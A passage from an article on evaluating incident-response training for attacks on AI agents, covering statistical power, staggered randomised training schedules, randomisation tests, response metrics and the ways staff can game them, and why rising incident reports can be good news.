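This gives 7.84 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 organisations in each group, followed for a year. If the researchers instead measured how many people recognise a simulated attack, and training raised that from 40% to 60%, they would need 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people in each group. A study using simulated attacks needs far fewer participants because every participant faces an attack and the expected difference is larger.

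All four rates are illustrative. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical firm's chance of a significant security incident within a year at 9.3%. At that rate, detecting a reduction of a quarter would still take about 2,200 organisations in each group. The figure covers security incidents of every kind, so the risk from attacks on agents alone is lower.

A single company can't reliably tell whether a security measure works by waiting to see if breaches fall. *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) simulated a very large firm that suffers about one breach every three years and then adopts a measure that cuts the rate by a quarter. In only 48% of the simulations did the firm have fewer breaches in the five years after the measure than in the five years before, and in 29% it had more. The comparison became reliable only with about 250 years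 of data before the measure and another 250 after.

Response times have a similar problem. A second simulation, in *Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025), was based on software outages. It needed about 4,000 incidents in each group to reliably detect a 10% reduction in their duration, and about 100 to detect a 50% reduction. A company whose agents are attacked twice a year would need about 50 years of records before the training and another 50 after it, even if the training halved its response time.

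A company should still review each real incident, because the trace may show that a responder skipped a step they had practised. Such a review can provide enough evidence to fix a lesson or a playbook, but not enough to conclude that the course works.

### Staggering the training

A company can use simulated attacks to compare trained and untrained staff fairly without leaving anyone untrained for long. It draws lots to decide who takes the course first, and the people still waiting serve as the untrained group. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* (Lee, Middleton and Mahar, 2024) recommends it when everyone will receive the intervention anyway. Few security teams can release all their staff at once, so most would have to stagger the training regardless.

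A team of 12 could split into three groups of four. Everyone takes a test at the start of each month, and one group takes the course mid-month.

| Group | January test | February test | March test | April test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained in mid-January | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| B, trained in mid-February | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| C, trained in mid-March | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

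The February and March tests matter most, because trained and untrained people face the same case on the same day. An easy March case would be easy for both groups, whereas in a simple before-and-after comparison like KnowBe4's it would look like a success for the course.

Someone other than the manager has to draw the order of training, or the keenest people may go first. In *The effect of training doctors in communication skills on women's satisfaction*, a trial in Damascus hospitals, a statistician drew the order from a coded list without knowing which hospital each code stood for. A security team can do the same by having a colleague from another department draw numbered slips.

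Each test should mix harmless traces with a case that no trainee has seen. The case should differ from those in the lessons, as ShadowLeak differs from EchoLeak. All trainees should take the test within a few hours of each other, before anyone can pass on the answers.

The person scoring the answers shouldn't know who has been trained. A second colleague can replace names with codes, shuffle the answer sheets and remove remarks such as "as we learned last week". For a drill, the scorer can work from system logs, which record when refunds stopped but not who had been trained. Some participants may try harder because they know whether they have been trained, and this design can't prevent that.

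Each group is tested again three and six months after its course, to see how much of any gain has faded. Everyone has been trained by then, so the two cases have to be balanced differently. Half of each group can take case X at three months and case Y at six, while the other half takes them in the opposite order. If the team also runs monthly drills, the retests measure the combined effect of the course and the drills.

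Trained staff will probably share what they learned with colleagues who are still waiting for the course. This is good for the company, but it narrows the gap between the groups and makes the course look less effective than it is.

### What a team of 12 can learn

Twelve people are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose that in February three of the four trained people (75%) find the planted text, compared with two of the eight untrained people (25%). If the course did nothing, the same five people would have found it anyway, and the random draw would have put at least three of them in the trained group about 15% of the time.

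This is called a randomisation test, and it can also combine the results of several tests. There are 34,650 ways to divide 12 people into three ordered groups of four. Software calculates the average gap between trained and untrained scores for the actual draw and for every other possible draw. If fewer than 5% of the draws produce a gap at least as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation.

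Where it can, the company should draw lots to set the order in which individuals, rather than whole shifts, take the training. Three shifts can go in only six orders, so even a perfect result would have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. People on the same shift also learn from each other, and Lee and colleagues warn that treating members of a group as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

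*Power of a randomization test* (Bouwmeester and Jongerling, 2020) cites an earlier simulation in which a study of four people had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 1.5 standard deviations. If one person's containment times typically vary by 8 minutes from drill to drill, the course would have to shorten them by 12 minutes for a study of that size to have the same chance of detecting the change. Having 12 people helps, but the paper's own simulations use at least 15 measurements per person, and the plan above provides four before the retests.

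More measurements are practical for short tasks. Wright, Mostazir and colleagues (2022), in *Adapted Behavioural Activation for Bipolar Depression*, studied a therapy with 12 people. They randomly assigned each person a wait of three to eight weeks, recorded symptoms weekly, and compared each person's scores with their own earlier ones. Nine people had stable symptoms while they waited, and six of them improved by a clinically significant amount. A responder could revoke a test token every week in the same way, though practising that often would itself improve the skill.

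Some of the most useful findings need no statistics. If nine of the 12 can't find the page for revoking a token, the playbook needs a link to it. If one analyst misses every false memory entry, that person needs more practice. If all 12 contain the agent in time, the success rate among similar staff is probably at least 78%, which is some evidence of readiness but doesn't show that the course caused it.

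Companies could also pool their results. If 16 teams of 12 used the same cases and each team split its members into two groups at random, the study would have 192 people. A simple comparison of two groups needs 190 to detect a rise from 40% to 60%.

### Five measures and how people game them

The exercise scoring sheet used versions of several of these measures. A company needs fixed definitions to compare results over time. For each measure, it also needs a check that would catch the easiest way to improve the number without improving the response.

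| Measure | Definition | How people can game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | From the first evidence a responder could have seen until someone names the agent as the source | Start the clock when someone opens a ticket, or leave out attacks nobody noticed | Take the start time from system logs, and report missed attacks |
| Time to contain | From the same starting point until a test shows that the harmful action no longer works | Switch everything off at once, or declare success without a test | Have a colleague run the test, and count wrong shutdowns |
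| Share of evidence preserved | Complete, readable traces divided by all those the agent produced before containment | Copy everything while the agent keeps doing harm, or save many routine traces and lose the one that matters | List the essential items beforehand, and compare with time to contain |
| False alarms | Harmless cases that staff escalate as attacks, divided by all the harmless cases in the test | Escalate nothing | Report the share of real attacks missed beside it |
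| Wrong shutdowns | Times when staff switched off more than the playbook allowed on the evidence they had | Relabel them as "precautionary", or wait too long before acting | Have someone outside the team judge each case |

A wrong shutdown can do serious harm. SpecterOps' *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026) describes a team whose containment block disrupted so much of the business that the team had to reverse it and look for a narrower one. But a shutdown is correct if the evidence justified it at the time, even if the alert later proves harmless. Counting it as an error would teach people to hesitate.

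The mean can also mislead. If four responders contain an agent in 8, 10, 12 and 15 minutes and a fifth takes four hours, the mean is 57 minutes, which isn't close to any of their times. The median is 12. Benninghoff recommends the median or the geometric mean for this reason. The company should still report the slowest result separately, because an attacker may do most of the damage in those four hours. Someone who never notices the attack will have no containment time, so the company should count them as slower than everyone else rather than drop them.

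False-alarm rates that look small in class can be a serious problem at work. An analyst who wrongly escalates 5% of harmless traces makes one mistake in a test with 20 of them. If the same analyst checks 1,000 harmless traces in a month, they wrongly escalate 50, and that month may include only one real attack or none.

Training results are better used to fix lessons and playbooks than to set pay or rankings, which would give people more reason to game the measures. A company should also expect scores to change when it changes a definition. In *How do you know you are "Ready to Respond"?*, Rohrer and Brown (2024) describe a framework that scores the state of a team's playbooks and tools, and they show some scores falling after they add new measurements. They advise running the old and new versions side by side for at least one cycle.

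### When more incidents are good news

A successful course may increase the number of reported incidents, though managers may expect it to fall. Suppose attackers hijack a company's agents 40 times in a year and staff notice 10% of the attacks, which produces four reports. The next year there are 30 attacks, but trained staff notice 30% of them and file nine reports. Reports have more than doubled even though the company is safer.

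National figures have the same ambiguity. Cyentia Institute counts about 3,000 publicly reported incidents a quarter in 2024, up from about 450 in 2008, and attributes part of the early rise to new disclosure laws. Setting a target for fewer incidents also gives staff a reason not to report them. Engineers de Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, warn that judging a programme by raw incident counts creates "perverse incentives".

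An increase in reports is probably a good sign if the reports arrive earlier, staff find more of the problems before customers do, and the average loss per incident falls. It is probably a bad sign if total losses rise and customers are still the ones reporting the problems. To tell whether staff are noticing attacks better or there are just more attacks, the company can stage a known number of simulated attacks without notice. If staff reported two out of ten last year and report six out of ten equally difficult ones this year, they have become better at noticing attacks, regardless of how many real ones there were.
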